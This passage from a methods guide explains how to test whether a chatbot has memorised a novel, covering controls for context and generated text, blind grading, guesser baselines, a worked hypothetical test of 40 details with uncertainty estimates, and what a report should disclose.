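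As in tests of exact wording, the tester should give both conditions the same number of attempts and combine the attempts by the same rule. The amount of generated text also matters, since even filler can make a model more accurate. A staged session produces a lot of text, so it is useful to add a third condition in which the model spends the same number of turns on a different novel, and writes about as much, before it gets the question. If the model does as well in this condition as in the staged one, the related context isn't what helped.

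She also must choose the details and write the questions before she sees any output. Otherwise she may be tempted to add a detail because the chatbot has just produced it. Opening the book at random pages is a reasonable way to choose. Each question needs a single right answer, and she should write down which variants she will accept. Jackson and colleagues revised or removed ambiguous questions for this reason, narrowing one about a contract case, for example, by adding the court and the year.

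The last control is to show the grader the answers in mixed order, without the conversations, so that the marks can't depend on the condition. If the grader is a model, people need to check a sample of its marks. Jackson and colleagues compared several models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human marking. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' labels. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the set, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 percent. A grader that is wrong 10 percent of the time would mismark about four details in a test of 40, which could create or hide a difference between conditions.

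Human markers make mistakes too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that people who annotated medical answers missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. A model that also looked for errors gave the reviewers more possible errors to check, but it worked best alongside the human annotators, and the reviewers still didn't always agree. For a small test, two people can mark every answer separately, then discuss the ones they marked differently.

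### When an inference looks like recall

A correct answer that nobody could have guessed by chance may still not come from memory of the text. The journalist Kelsey Piper had noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished writing, and in *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes trying the same thing with his own. On 17 April 2026, he wrote two paragraphs about a wrestling move from Brazilian jiu-jitsu. He cleared his custom instructions, hid his name, opened a private chat and told Claude not to search. Claude named him, and he reports that it did so reliably.

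He had only just written the paragraphs, so Claude could not have memorised them. He also thinks he had hardly mentioned the sport online before. Claude must have inferred the answer, probably from his style, using what it had learned in training about him and his earlier writing. Someone who didn't know when he wrote the paragraphs could easily have taken the answer as proof that they were in the training data.

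Stevens didn't report how many times he tried. He also gave Claude a hint by saying in the prompt that another session had already identified him, which suggests a writer with a fair amount of published work. The introduction alone never produced his name, so the paragraphs mattered. A stronger test would put other people's paragraphs about the same sport after the same introduction and count how often Claude still named Stevens.

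Removing names from a text doesn't prevent this kind of inference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o part of a company's conference call with investors after replacing the names, numbers, places and dates. The model still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter and year. The result doesn't show whether it remembered the call itself or worked out the answer from clues about shipping delays and a large order. A tester who renames the characters in *Frankenstein* will have the same problem.

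Forum writers sometimes report that a chatbot knows details of their posts with search off. These reports are useful leads, but the chatbot may have learned the details from someone else's quotation or guessed them from the writer's usual opinions. To test this, the writer can choose questions about several old posts in advance and ask similar questions about posts written after the model's training data ended. A friend who knows the writer's views but hasn't read the posts can answer the same questions, as a baseline for how much can be guessed from context alone.

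### A worked test of 40 details

In a hypothetical test, a tester chooses 40 details from a novel and asks a chatbot about each one twice, once with a single question and once after supplying context in stages, using a fresh session each time. People who have never read the novel then answer the same questions with the same context.

| | Single question | After staging |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 22 |
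| Wrong | 10 | 14 |
| Abstained | 18 | 4 |
| Guessers' right answers | 2 | 8 |
| Share of details recovered | 30% | 55% |
| Share recovered minus guessers' share | 25% | 35% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 55% | 61% |

Subtracting the guessers' score in each condition leaves 10 details for the single question and 14 after staging, a gain of 4 details, or 10 percentage points. Before this correction, the gain was 10 details, or 25 points, but the guessers also gained 6 details, or 15 points, from the staged context.

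The chatbot also made more mistakes after staging, 14 instead of 10, because it answered many questions on which it had abstained before. The answers it gave became slightly more reliable, since most of the extra ones were right. Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false detail does. If a wrong answer counts against the score as much as a right one counts for it, the net score rises from 5 to 20. If a wrong answer counts more than two and a half times as much, staging makes the overall result worse.

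The subtraction relies on an assumption: that the chatbot gets as many details right by guessing as the guessers do, and that it doesn't remember any of those details. Some of them it may well remember, in which case the subtraction takes away too much. Suppose instead that guessable details are equally common among those it remembers and those it doesn't. If *r* is the share it remembers and *g* is the guessers' success rate, the share it gets right is

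r + (1 − r)g,

because it has to guess only at what it doesn't remember. Solving for *r* gives 26 percent for the single question and 44 percent after staging, so the gain is about 17 points.

The true gain could also be smaller than 10 points. A model trained on thousands of novels may guess better than the people did. If it could guess 12 details from the staged context instead of 8, the subtraction would leave 10 details in both conditions and no gain. The model also abstained on 18 of the single questions, while the guessers answered everything they could, so subtracting 2 details there may be too much and make the single question look worse than it was.

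With only 40 details, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The uncertainty depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose staging turned 12 wrong answers or abstentions into right ones and lost 2 right answers, while the guessers gained 7 and lost 1. If the details are independent and the guessers' results are unrelated to the chatbot's, the 95 percent range is about 8 to 42 points for the apparent gain and about −11 to 31 points for the corrected gain. We therefore can't conclude from this test that staging helped the chatbot remember more. If the proportions stayed the same, the test would need about 180 details for the corrected gain's range to exclude zero.

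The rise in the reliability of its answers from 55 to 61 percent is even less certain and could easily be due to chance. Repeating the whole test would help show how much the results vary. *FlagEval Findings Report* used a test of almost the same size, with 39 questions, and the share of right answers typically varied by 2 to 6 points between runs of the same model.

### What a high or low score establishes

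A positive result sets a lower limit on what the model has stored. In the invented test, the corrected score after staging is 35 percent, with a range of about 15 to 55. If the guessers' scores are a fair estimate of what the chatbot could get right by guessing, it very probably holds at least six of the 40 details, though it is unclear whether staging brought out more of them. It may hold many others that neither set of prompts reached. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same argument about economic figures, since a different prompt may bring out a value that the first one missed. The result does not show where the chatbot learned the details, which could have come from a study guide.

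A negative result is much less conclusive. The chatbot abstained on 18 of the single questions but answered at least 14 of those after staging, and some of those answers may have come from memory. The 4 on which it still abstained may concern details it never stored, failed to recall, or was not confident enough to state. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding might show that it did store some of these details.

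### What to disclose

A report of such a test should state:

- the model and version, the date, the settings, and whether search, tools and stored memories were off
- the text and edition, and any control text
- how and when the tester chose the details, with the questions and accepted answers
- the full conversations, including failed attempts
- the number of attempts and the amount of generated text in each condition
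- the counts of right, wrong, unverifiable and abstained answers
- who the guessers were, what they saw and how they scored
- who or what marked the answers, whether the marker knew the condition, and how often people agreed with the marks
- the assumption behind any correction for guessing, and the range of uncertainty
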